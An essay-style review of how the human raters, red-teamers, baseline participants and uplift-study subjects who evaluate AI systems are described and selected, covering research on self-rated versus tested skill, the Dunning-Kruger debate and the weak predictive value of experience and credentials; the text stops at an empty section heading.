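# Self-reported expertise and tested skill among the people who evaluate AI systems

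## What does it mean for an AI evaluator to be skilled?

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Developers use the results to decide whether a system is ready for release, and regulators use them too. Software does much of the scoring, but people still label test data, judge answers that can't be scored by formula, attack models to find their faults, and take the same tests as the models to provide scores for comparison. The results depend on how well those people do their jobs. Psychologists have spent decades studying how to measure a person's skill at a task, as part of psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities and traits. Reports on AI systems mostly leave out such measurements and describe the evaluators by their degrees, their years in the field and sometimes their own ratings of their expertise.

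In a typical case, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's AWS AI Labs built a tool that writes tests for AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps). To check the tests' quality, they had three "expert annotators" compare them with tests from a simpler set-up. Their paper, *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, describes the annotators in a single parenthesis, as having at least three years of experience in machine-learning or AI engineering, expertise in developing agents, and no earlier involvement in the project.

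From that, a reader learns mostly who the three annotators were, and little about the quality of their 200 judgements. They weren't beginners, and they had no stake in the tool. The paper also gives details that many others leave out: the annotators did not know which system had produced which output, each had two hours of training with five practice cases and a calibration round, and they took 68 minutes per case on average. These are sensible precautions against bias and haste. But Zhou and colleagues report no trial on cases where somebody already knew the right verdict, so it is only a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one, that these engineers can tell a good test from a bad one. This matters because the paper uses the majority verdict of the three to check an automated judge. If the three were wrong together, the automated judge was marked correct for making the same mistake. *Illusions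 of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how language-technology papers report human evaluation, found that such thin description is common.

### Four jobs, and what doing them well would mean

People take part in AI evaluation in at least four roles, and being skilled means something different in each.

Raters judge what a model produces, while annotators, in the stricter sense, label a test set before anyone runs a model on it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* and note that researchers often use "annotator" for both. In either case, good work means getting the verdict or label right, but tasks differ so much in difficulty that someone could be excellent at one and hopeless at another. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, people saw a question, the correct answer and the model's answer,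 and marked the model right or wrong. Because they could see the correct answer, they only had to read carefully. The AWS annotators were not given a correct answer, so they had to work through two evaluation plans and two bodies of code and find what was wrong with each.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as "adversarially probing generative AI systems to surface harms". A good red-teamer finds harmful behaviour the system is really capable of, especially the serious kinds, in the time available. This is hard to score because nobody knows how many faults there are to find, so ten discoveries might be nearly all of them or a tiny fraction. Performance also depends on the exercise. In the 228 instances of red-teaming that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some of them automated, the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes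 to two weeks. Some briefs asked for any harm and others named one area, such as medicine. The people ranged from participants with no stated qualifications to licensed professionals and security practitioners. The instructions limit which harms can come to light, so a一 fine security tester whose brief covers only bad medical advice may find very little, and that result would be almost no evidence about their ability.

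Human-baseline participants take the same tests as models so that the models' scores can be compared with human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with human cognition, recommends testing people under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. It also recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Under that design, an ideal participant is a typical member of that population who makes a proper effort, and a sample full of exceptionally able people would distort the baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, uses experts instead. Its organisers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to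 16 hours beforehand, and took the best human attempt at each task as the expert baseline. Good performance in TasteVal means something close to the best an able researcher can do within the budget.

An uplift study measures how much an AI system improves what people can do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a form in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system and compare the results. Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to the guidelines, the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to what bad actors could do, and OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions, measured without human participants.

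Participants in an uplift study must be as skilled as the study says they are and try hard in whichever group they are assigned to, but they don't have to be good at the task. In a study of novices, a participant whose competence goes unnoticed distorts the results more than one who fails, so the guidelines ask researchers to define carefully whether they mean novices or experts, and people used to AI or new to it. Reports don't always distinguish this role from others. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of how far a model helps non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, beyond what they could do with the internet. The organisers sorted volunteers by their coursework and their experience with language models, and called the result "527 usable red teams". The relevant check was how little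 these people knew about weapons, but a reader who took the label literally would look for skill at attacking models.

### Four kinds of evidence about a person

If the role is clear, we might have four kinds of information about how well a person fills it: how good they say they are, what is on their CV, what their colleagues think of them, and how they did on tests. In ordinary speech, people call all four "expertise".

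*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), a study from outside AI, shows how to measure experts' credentials, self-ratings, peer ratings and accuracy separately. The researchers ran six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. They recorded each person's years of relevant experience, number of publications and highest qualification. Participants privately rated themselves and everyone else in the room from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on a set of questions. Each workshop then answered between five and ten factual questions with known answers, and the researchers measured how far each person was from the truth. People commonly believe that more experienced, better qualified and more highly regarded experts will also be more accurate. The paper calls this belief the "social expectation hypothesis" because it still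 has to be tested.

AI papers tend to treat credentials, self-rated expertise and tested skill as the same thing. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used people with "demonstrated domain expertise" to check the items of a new questionnaire, and defined that expertise as having written at least one peer-reviewed publication on value alignment or on building psychological scales. A publication is a biographical marker, which shows that a paper got through review, possibly with several co-authors. Two of the seven experts, both postdocs with doctorates, qualified by their CVs but did not rate themselves as experts in either field. Neither their CVs nor their self-ratings show whether they can spot a badly worded questionnaire item.

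*LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce language-modelling research, chose its specialists partly by their standing among peers. They had to meet two of three conditions: a doctorate or several publications; two first-author papers at leading venues in the past five years; or service as a reviewer or a comparable reputation as shown by citations. These demanding conditions may well select capable people, but they concern the specialists' careers rather than their skill at checking code, which was the job.

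*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a paper on forecasting, draws the clearest distinction between expertise and skill. Experts can be identified from their résumés, while skilled forecasters are the people who do well when their accuracy is rigorously tracked over enough questions that luck mostly averages out. How closely expertise and skill go together therefore has to be measured. The distinction isn't specific to forecasting and applies fairly easily to rating or red-teaming AI systems.

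*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) defines expertise as knowledge of a particular domain, gained by experience or training, that leads to "superior, reproducible performance". By this definition, an astrologer whose predictions don't come true is not an expert, even one who reasons fluently and consistently about the stars and has a reputation for it. Larrick and Feiler disagree with Atanasov and Himmelstein over vocabulary, but they all reject reputation and credentials as proof that a person can do the task.

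An evaluator also has to be skilled at the right task. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (2019) notes that colleagues may regard senior hospital doctors as experts because they know a great deal, but wide knowledge does not necessarily make someone good at seeing what is in a scan. Atanasov and Himmelstein group multiple-choice knowledge tests with résumé facts and self-reports, as measures of expertise rather than of forecasting skill itself. A knowledge quiz is better evidence than a person's word, but a work sample, which tests people on the same kind of task as the job, is closer to the job itself. In a work sample, a rater would rate outputs and a red-teamer would attack a model.

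### The terms of measurement

Testing a rater requires something to score them against, such as a reference answer, which is the answer a study treats as correct. If the reference answer dates a treaty to 1987 and a rater passes a model's answer of 1978, the rater has made a mistake that anyone can count. Much professional judgement has no reference answer. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, give the examples of a film review, a student's grade and a judge's sentence, and much of what AI raters do looks more like these than like checking dates. They suggest treating the judge as a measuring instrument that should respond differently to things that differ and alike to things that are alike. They add that a person can do both and still be wrong.

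Correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together across a group of people, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If raters with more years in the field also match the reference answers more often, years and accuracy have a positive correlation. To compute r, one converts each person's two scores to standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above or below the group average, multiplies the two together, and averages the products over the group. At r = 0.3, the best guess for someone one standard deviation above average in experience is that they will be 0.3 standard deviations above average in accuracy, though individuals will vary widely around that guess.

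Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when one repeats it on the same people. A rating test that puts someone at the top of the group on Monday and near the bottom on Thursday has very little. What AI papers usually report is a relative of this, the agreement between different raters, and they often correct it for luck with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

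Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score a lot. Two raters who each pass 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so two raters with that pass rate who agree 91% of the time have a kappa of only 0.5. The AWS annotators reached 0.923, which is very high, on a version of kappa for three or more raters.

Validity is how well a measure captures or predicts what it is meant to. A quiz on machine-learning vocabulary might be reliable, giving the same scores every time, and still have little validity as a test of who will notice a false step in a model's argument. Validity depends on what a test is used for, since the same quiz might be a valid exam for an introductory course. Reliability limits how valid a test can be. In the standard model of test scores, a test with a reliability of 0.49 cannot be expected to correlate above 0.7 (the square root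 of 0.49) with anything, however well chosen its questions.

High reliability does not guarantee skill because, as Weiss and colleagues put it, "people may agree on poor answers". Papers most often go wrong by overlooking this. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI-written text, hired 36 "experts in writing" and then picked the five who had agreed most with the other annotators to re-check all the annotations. That may have removed some careless people, but it would also have removed anyone who kept noticing a flaw that the rest had missed.

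### What a wrong description costs

The damage a weak evaluator does depends on their role. For example, when a red team finds nothing, either the model is sound or the team wasn't good enough, and the report looks the same in both cases. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain dangerous flaw, and that a strong team would find the flaw 90% of the time if it were there, but a weak team only 20% of the time. After a team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls to about 9% if the team was strong, but only to about 44% if it was weak. If the developer calls the weak team "experts", readers will think the chance of a flaw is about 9% when it is about 44%.

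A low human baseline may come from a hard test or from people who were unsuited to it, tired or badly briefed. In the second case, the baseline is too easy to beat and makes the model look more capable than it is. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raised this doubt about SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests, where the people who set the human score on a task about word meanings were not lexicographers. A model called "superhuman" on such a test has only done better than the particular people who took it.

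An uplift study that misdescribes its participants' skill can underestimate or overestimate how much an AI system helps. If the supposed novices already know how to do the task, the group without AI does well, and the system may seem to add little. If they are much less skilled than the people a safety team is worried about, they may fail even with good help, which also makes the system seem harmless. Or they may have so much room to improve that the system seems more helpful than it would be to those people.

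Annotators' mistakes last longest because they end up in the answer key. A model then loses a mark for answering the affected question correctly, and no one can tell why from the scores.

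## How closely do people's ratings of their own skill match their tested performance?

The easiest way to find out whether someone is skilled enough to write an answer key is to ask them, which a recruitment form can do with one question and a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers in psychology, education, medicine and management have compared such self-ratings with performance in thousands of studies. People who rate themselves higher tend to perform better, but the tendency is modest and has many exceptions.

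### Twenty-two meta-analyses

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of how self-ratings relate to performance, each pooling the results of many studies. They covered subjects ranging from schoolwork and intelligence to sport, medicine and paid jobs. Performance was measured by a test score, a grade, or the opinion of a teacher or supervisor. The average correlation was 0.29. All 22 correlations were positive, and 21 were between 0.09 and 0.39. The exception was a meta-analysis of language skill, at 0.63, and leaving it out lowers the average only to 0.28.

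The result is steady for such a mixed collection of meta-analyses, and even the type of question made little difference. The average correlation was 0.29 in the seven meta-analyses where people evaluated their own skill or performance, and 0.30 in the seven on self-efficacy (the belief that one can reach a given goal). The second decimal place is not very reliable, because Zell and Krizan gave every meta-analysis the same weight, whether it covered 1,122 people or 125,308, and some of the underlying studies appear in more than one of them.

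They also looked for conditions under which people know themselves better. For some of these comparisons they had very little to go on.

| What Zell and Krizan compared | Average correlations | Meta-analyses behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a specific skill / rating ability in general | 0.28 / 0.18 | 7 |
| Objective scoring / scoring by someone's judgement | 0.30 / 0.22 | 4 / 4 |
| Familiar task / unfamiliar task | 0.32 / 0.26 | 2 |
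| Simple task / complex task | 0.32 / 0.20 | 2 |
| Self-rating before the task / after it | 0.27 / 0.29 | 4 |
| Corrected for measurement error / uncorrected | 0.35 / 0.27 | 10 |

The best-supported practical finding is that specific questions about skill predict performance better than general ones. Someone's opinion of their free throws should predict their free throws better than their opinion of how athletic they are, partly because "athletic" lets them think of whichever sport they are best at. A form should therefore ask a prospective rater about a task such as checking proofs or medical advice, rather than about "expertise". But even specific self-ratings had a correlation of only 0.28 with tested performance.

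The apparent advantage of objective scoring depends on the meta-analysis on language. The 0.30 comes from four meta-analyses, and the other three average about 0.19, which is lower than the figure for subjective scoring. The finding about complexity is also weak. Its two meta-analyses gave 0.10 and 0.53 for simple tasks, and 0.15 and 0.24 for complex ones. However these figures are paired, one of the two meta-analyses found slightly better self-knowledge on complex tasks. People may still judge themselves more accurately on simple tasks, but these results provide little evidence for it.

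People rate themselves no more accurately after a task than before it, which is surprising because doing the task should teach them something about their skill. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing opinion of themselves affects how hard a task feels, so those who think they are bad at something find the same test harder than those who think they are good at it, even when they score the same.

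Correcting for measurement error removes the limit that an unreliable test puts on a correlation. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability estimates the correlation that a perfectly reliable test would have shown. With a reliability of 0.6, for example, 0.27 becomes 0.35, the same change seen across the ten meta-analyses that reported both versions. *You (don't) know best what you can do* (Patzl, 2021) found a similar change for intelligence, from 0.31 to 0.39. The higher figures are probably closer to the relation between self-ratings and skill itself. However, some corrections also remove the noise in the self-ratings, which will still be there when someone uses them to select evaluators.

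### Why language and nonverbal skill are so far apart

The lowest correlation, 0.09, was for nonverbal skill, such as telling from someone's manner whether they are lying. Zell and Krizan attribute both the highest and lowest correlations to differences in feedback. People who speak a foreign language badly find out because others misunderstand or correct them, and the right word or pronunciation is fairly clear. Liars seldom reveal their lies afterwards, so people who are bad at spotting lies mostly never find out and can go on believing that they read others well.

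This explanation is plausible, but each extreme comes from a single meta-analysis, and newer work has lowered the higher estimate. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* covers 67 studies and more than 68,500 participants, compared with fewer than 2,500 behind the 0.63, and its overall correlation is 0.466. The correlation for language is still well above the average for other skills. It varied with, among other things, the criteria people rated themselves against and whether they had training. Neither the number of points on the scale nor the order of self-rating and test made a significant difference.

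If people need feedback to rate their own skill accurately, then AI raters who judge a thousand answers without learning which verdicts were wrong are likely to have much the same trouble rating themselves as people who guess at lies.

For intelligence, later research has found nearly the same correlation between self-estimated and tested ability. Freund and Kasten (2012), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are*, found a correlation of 0.33. An update, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), added the studies published since and found 0.30 across 115 independent samples and 36,833 people. The researchers also repeated the analysis in nearly 5,000 defensible ways, varying which data they included and how they combined them, and 96% of the results were positive and statistically significant. Individual correlations ranged from -0.25 to 0.70, so the result of any single study could differ widely from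 the average. People judged their numerical ability best, which again suggests that feedback helps, since mistakes in everyday arithmetic are easy to notice.

Self-ratings can do better than this under good conditions. Groß and Christiner (2026), in *Trusting self-evaluation*, tested 104 people on music and language. The music tasks were singing "Happy Birthday" for a panel of musicians and spotting wrong notes, mistuned voices and misplaced beats. The language tasks were reading a fable aloud, imitating Mandarin and Tagalog, and recognising unfamiliar sound patterns. Self-ratings correlated with performance at 0.60 for music and 0.44 for language. Participants rated themselves after the tasks, on several statements for each subject, and few recruitment forms come close to this. Some of the music statements were about the song they had just sung. For language, Groß and Christiner used only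 the statements about general ability, because the three about specific tasks didn't form a reliable scale. The gap between the two correlations may therefore have as much to do with the questions as with differences between music and language.

### What a correlation of 0.29 amounts to

Suppose that self-rating and skill both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and correlate at 0.29. The chance that someone above the median in self-rating is also above the median in skill is then

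$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.29)}{\pi} \approx 0.59$$

If two people are picked at random, the calculated chance that the one with the higher self-rating is also the more skilled is about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. A manager who always hires whichever of two candidates rates themselves higher will therefore choose the weaker one about four times in ten.

Selecting the people who rate themselves highest helps a bit more. The top fifth by self-rating average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean self-rating. Given the correlation of 0.29 between self-rating and skill, they average about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in skill. About a third of them are in the top fifth for skill, compared with a fifth of people chosen at random, and roughly another third are below the median.

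An organiser with a thousand applicants and fifty places could sensibly use self-ratings to decide whom to test first. In a report on three annotators, though, a self-rating is weak evidence about any one of them, whether it is high or low. Two of the seven experts who checked the value-alignment questionnaire did not rate themselves as experts in either relevant field, but that is little reason to think they were worse at checking it than the other five. With the correlation of 0.60 that Groß and Christiner found for music, the 59% would become 70%, and the top fifth would average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Self-ratings would then be a real help in hiring, but still not a substitute for a test.

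### Three studies of programmers

Programming is a useful case because it is skilled professional work that researchers can test objectively, and some AI evaluators do something very similar. The findings of three studies seem to conflict on whether programmers' self-ratings can be trusted.

For *Measuring Programming Experience* (2012), Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues gave 128 students at three German universities a questionnaire and then 40 minutes for ten tasks, mostly working out what a piece of Java code would print. Students' ratings of their own programming experience from 1 to 10 correlated at 0.54 with the number of correct answers, although only 70 students answered that question because of a technical fault. The correlation was 0.40 when students rated themselves against classmates and 0.29 when they rated themselves against experts with 20 years of practice. Feigenspan and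 colleagues recommend self-ratings for studies of students like these, but warn that the questions may work differently for professionals.

Peitek, Bergum and colleagues (2022), in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, tested 27 students and 10 full-time programmers. Participants had an hour to read up to 32 short programs and work out the results, and were scored on correct answers per minute. Their ratings of themselves against their peers correlated with this score at 0.59, their ratings against a programmer with ten years' experience at 0.38, and their years of programming at 0.15. Peitek and colleagues conclude that the participants were "keenly aware of their proficiency level".

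Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl are much less impressed by self-ratings in *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*. They tested 104 professional Java developers at two companies, one in Poland and one in Ukraine, on five programming tasks from a previously validated tool. Self-rated programming skill, from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), correlated with the test at 0.29. When two developers gave themselves different ratings, the one with the higher rating was more skilled 65% of the time. This is higher than the 59% calculated above, mainly because it leaves out pairs with equal ratings. The correlation with the test was about the same for years of experience (0.28) and lower for the company's grading of developers as junior, intermediate or senior (0.14). Jørgensen and colleagues recommend testing developers on samples of work instead.

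Two of the three have a financial interest in the company that owns the test, so that advice calls for some caution. But the company engineer who produced the skill scores didn't see the developers' background information, and 0.29 is exactly Zell and Krizan's average, so there's no particular reason to doubt the number.

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A correlation of 0.59 in a sample of 37 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.77. For 0.29 among 104 people, the range is about 0.10 to 0.46, which overlaps with the first. Peitek and colleagues also collected 49 measures of experience, and Feigenspan and colleagues asked 18 questions. When researchers try many questions on one group, the strongest correlations are usually partly due to chance and would be weaker in a new group. Still, the student figures are high enough to suggest that chance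 alone doesn't explain them.

One possible explanation is the comparison group. Students know how they compare with their classmates, but few have watched an expert with 20 years of experience at work. Both student studies found higher correlations when students compared themselves with peers than with experts. Jørgensen and colleagues' scale didn't name a group, and the typical junior developer at the stronger of their two companies scored higher than the typical intermediate developer at the weaker one. If developers were comparing themselves with colleagues, combining the two companies would lower the correlation. The correlations within each company were only a little higher, at 0.30 and 0.37. And the best question in Feigenspan and colleagues' study, the scale from 1 to 10, didn't name a comparison group either.

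The same question is unresolved in research on intelligence. Freund and Kasten found that self-estimates were more valid when people compared themselves with a clearly specified group. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* found a similar advantage for relative scales in simple comparisons, but it disappeared once the analysis accounted for the kind of ability and participants. Naming the group takes no effort and makes the answers easier to interpret, so it's probably worth doing, but it's unlikely to make a weak measure strong.

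Asking more specific questions helped less than Zell and Krizan's averages would suggest. Feigenspan and colleagues tested students in Java, and Jørgensen and colleagues tested professionals. In both studies, self-rated skill in Java predicted the score no better than the general question did (correlations of 0.28 against 0.54 for the students, and 0.27 against 0.29 for the professionals). "Java" may still be too broad. When the professionals read descriptions of actual tasks and rated how well they knew what to do, their answers predicted their scores somewhat better (0.37).

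Jørgensen and colleagues also asked the developers how long each task would take, and on some tasks this was the most informative question. One task, writing tests for a small program, looked laborious but was quick. The correlation between estimated time and skill for that task was -0.50, because more skilled developers were better at seeing how little there was to do. The researchers left each task out of the skill score when they analysed estimates for it, so the figure isn't circular. For four larger projects, there was almost no relation between estimated time and skill. The question may have worked where it did because it takes some skill to answer, which makes it a small test.

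Differences in the spread of skill are another possible reason, though they don't fit the three studies very well. People who differ a lot are easier to rank, so correlations shrink in uniform groups. If a group has only half the usual spread of skill, a correlation of 0.59 falls to about 0.34. Feigenspan and colleagues' students were at almost the same stage of their degrees, which should have lowered the correlation, but it was high. The correlation was low among the professionals, whose experience ranged from under one year to 27 years. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because people with very different amounts of experience may not differ much in skill. If an organiser has already selected members of an expert panel for ability, self-ratings will be even worse at telling them apart.

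The explanation with the best outside support is that students judge their own skill more accurately than other people do. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* found stronger correlations in student samples than in the general population, even after controlling for other factors. Zell and Krizan's averages fit this pattern, at 0.33 for academic ability and 0.26 for skills at work. Students also get marks far more often than most professionals do. But the difference in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* was only about 0.08, so it can't explain the whole gap between the programming studies. Most expert evaluators are working adults, so Jørgensen and colleagues' 0.29 is the safer guide for them.

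### Being ranked correctly and being overrated

A correlation doesn't show whether people's self-ratings are too high. Suppose five raters get 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of their verdicts right, and each believes their score is 10 points higher. All five overrate themselves, but the correlation between their self-ratings and their scores is 1, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order or spacing. A group's average self-rating could also match its average score even if the individual self-ratings were unrelated to the individual scores.

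Zell and Krizan point out that their 22 correlations don't show whether people overrate themselves, although they think other research shows that overrating is more common than underrating. Groß and Christiner report a "negligible mean bias" between self-rating and performance, but they had converted both to standardised scores. Standardising sets each average to about zero, so the average difference had to be close to zero too, however much the participants overrated or underrated themselves.

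Correlation matters more than bias in hiring, since the organiser only has to rank candidates correctly. Bias also matters when a report describes its evaluators. If a paper says that its annotators rated their expertise at 4 out of 5 on average, readers will treat that number as informative, but it could come from excellent annotators or from mediocre ones who overrate themselves.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

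The best-known claim about bias is that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. This is called the Dunning-Kruger effect, after David Dunning and Justin Kruger, who described it in 1999. *Skill and self-knowledge* recounts one of their experiments, in which people took a test of logical reasoning and estimated how they had done compared with others. The bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. The top quarter underrated themselves, but by less.

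Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that judging a piece of work often takes the same knowledge as doing it, so unskilled people carry a "dual burden" of performing poorly and being unable to tell. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, will write bad sentences and fail to notice that they are bad. An AI evaluator's job is to judge work, so if this explanation is right, the people least fit for the job would also be the least likely to withdraw from it.

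The statistical objection is that much of the pattern would appear even if skilled and unskilled people had equally good insight. Suppose a group of people place themselves correctly on average, the correlation between self-placement and test score is 0.29, and both behave as in the earlier calculation. If we sort the group into quarters by test score, the bottom quarter average about the 12th percentile on the test but place themselves around the 40th. Because the correlation is weak, their self-placements are scattered over almost the whole range, so the average falls fairly near the middle. For the same reason, the top quarter average about the 88th percentile but place themselves around the 60th. This is regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measure are usually less extreme on another that correlates with it imperfectly. If everyone also adds twenty points out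 of vanity, the bottom quarter place themselves at the 60th percentile and the top quarter at the 80th, which looks a lot like what Kruger and Dunning found.

Noise in the test makes this worse. If someone of average ability has a bad day and lands in the bottom quarter, their sensible view of themselves will look inflated. McIntosh and Della Sala, psychologists at Edinburgh, object that the typical study uses the same score both to sort people into skilled and unskilled and to judge the accuracy of their self-ratings, so an unlucky score counts twice. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, propose an explanation based on the limits of the scale. A person who scores 0 out of 10 can't underestimate their score, so any error must be an overestimate.

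Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replies that several studies have avoided these problems. In one, economics students predicted their exam mark, and the researchers grouped them by their grades in earlier courses, so that bad luck in the exam couldn't put anyone in the bottom group. The effect shrank but didn't go away. In two others, each with more than 3,500 people, the statistical model that best fit the results had poor performers being worse at telling which of their answers were right. Dunning also describes a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Thirty-six failed, and only three of those realised it before seeing a video of themselves.

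The exam study is the best of these answers because it deals directly with the double use of one score. The resuscitation class is weaker evidence for the specific claim. It shows that failing students can be unaware of failing, but if hardly anyone in the class expected to fail, this would have happened even if unskilled students were no worse than others at judging their own skill.

Other researchers remain unconvinced. *Skill and self-knowledge*, subtitled an "empirical refutation" of the dual-burden account, tested that account with a reasoning task and newer methods of measuring how well people judge their own answers. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) reports a study in which people rated their intelligence in percentiles. The results largely failed to support the effect when analyzed with a method that avoids sorting people into groups. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger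 effect in creativity* reached the conclusion in its title. McIntosh and Della Sala themselves expect that the poorest performers may often be the worst at telling their successes from their failures. They add that this wouldn't make those people overconfident, because someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones might just as well doubt the right ones.

Jørgensen and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers, whose skill they measured separately from their time estimates. The least skilled quarter underestimated the larger projects. Their average estimate was 43 hours, compared with 66 hours in the most skilled quarter, and it was well below what other developers had needed or estimated on most of the projects. They greatly overestimated the small tasks, with an average of 278 minutes compared with 112 in the most skilled quarter, when most of the tasks took successful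 developers less than half an hour.

Dunning's last argument is that the pattern is real whatever produces it, and a statistics blog post, *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), had already conceded this. Even if regression to the mean explains everything, people who do badly on a test have still, on average, overestimated how they would do. This matters when selecting evaluators, because a low bar on self-rated skill won't keep weak candidates out. In Jørgensen and colleagues' sample of developers, the average self-rating was 3.3 out of 5 in the least skilled quarter, 3.3 in the next, 3.5 in the third and 4.0 in the most skilled. The best developers rated themselves higher than the rest, but these averages don't distinguish the worst developers from those just below the middle.

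## Which signs of expertise predict performance, and what does combining them add?

Someone choosing evaluators could ask candidates' peers about their expertise instead of asking the candidates, since peers may have seen them work and have less reason to flatter them. Burgman and colleagues could check how well this works because the specialists in their six workshops privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, before answering questions with known answers.

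The specialists agreed closely about who the experts were. Across all six workshops, a person's self-rating correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from everyone else, and the lowest correlation in any one workshop was 0.68. In some workshops, most participants were strangers who had heard only a brief summary of each other's training, experience and current role, which lasted about a minute in two of the workshops. In every workshop, people with more years of experience tended to get higher ratings from the others, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. The specialists probably agreed because they judged themselves and each other by the same basic facts about their backgrounds, so their agreement is limited evidence that self-ratings are accurate.

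The ratings were much worse at predicting accuracy. Participants answered each question privately, discussed the answers as a group and then answered again, so each of the six workshops gives two correlations between peer rating and accuracy. None of the twelve was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

I would be easy to read this as proof that reputation is worthless, but the study was too small for that.

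With 13 to 25 people in a workshop, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.40 to 0.55 to be statistically significant, and one of the twelve, at 0.44 among 20 people, fell short by less than 0.01. Nine of the twelve correlations were positive, meaning that more highly regarded people tended to be more accurate. Pooling the workshops, with larger ones weighted more heavily, gives a correlation of about 0.19 before discussion and 0.18 after it, and both plausible ranges run from just below zero to almost 0.4. Each workshop had only five to ten questions, so luck greatly affected everyone's score. Reputation was probably a weak sign of accuracy in these groups, much like self-ratings elsewhere.

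Burgman and colleagues also compared the most highly regarded person in each workshop with the average of the whole group's answers after discussion. The average did about as well or better in every workshop but one, where the most highly regarded person did slightly better. A project may therefore get better answers by averaging several people's answers than by finding the person with the best reputation.

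### Years of experience and degrees

Experience is one of the weakest predictors of job performance, though it's the easiest sign of expertise to report. Zhou and colleagues, for example, reported that their annotators had "at least three years". Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, pooled 44 samples with 11,785 workers and found a correlation of 0.06 between workers' experience when hired and their later performance. Counting only experience with relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised it to 0.07. At either correlation, if both measures follow a bell curve, the more experienced of two workers performs better about 52 times in 100.

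*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a broader review, re-estimated how well common hiring methods predict job performance and also put years of experience at 0.07. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same group, sets out the practical consequences. An influential 1998 summary had put years of experience at 0.18. The agreement on 0.07 adds little support, since reviews of this kind tend to draw on the same studies.

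Most of the other estimates fell too, because earlier researchers had overcorrected them. Employers see only the performance of people they hired, who usually differ less from one another than the applicants did. This narrower range lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upward. Earlier researchers had based the size of the adjustment on studies that tested applicants and applied it to all studies, but about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees. Those employees hadn't been hired through the test being studied, so their range was barely narrower and the correlation needed little adjustment. Sackett and colleagues left the adjustment out where they had no sound basis for it.

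On the revised figures, the best predictors are specific to the job. Structured interviews, which usually ask every candidate the same job-related questions, have an average correlation of 0.42 with performance. The average is 0.40 for job knowledge tests, 0.33 for work samples (down from 0.54), 0.31 for general mental ability tests and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. The gap of 0.07 between knowledge tests and work samples is smaller than the usual variation from one setting to another for either method.

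These studies usually measure performance by asking a supervisor, whose opinion may depend on things other than skill. That could be one reason why Jørgensen and colleagues, who gave developers a programming test, found a correlation of 0.28 with years of experience. Another is that their sample included people with less than a year in the job, and people may learn more in their early years than in later ones. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that earlier experience predicts performance somewhat better when people have just started a new job, though few studies looked at this. Requiring at least three years of experience might therefore keep out beginners, but years of experience are a poor way to rank the people who meet that requirement.

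Feedback probably matters here, as it does for self-ratings. Burgman and colleagues point out that judgement does improve with experience in weather forecasting, where forecasters learn the next day whether they were right.

Grades are more informative than the degree itself. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and Krivacek (*Making the grade?*) found correlations in the 0.30s and 0.40s between academic and work performance when the grades came from courses in the student's main subject or from courses that assessed behaviour needed in the future job. These grades summarise many tests, some of them similar to work samples, whereas a credential such as a doctorate in biology shows only that the person passed.

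### What forecasting tournaments add

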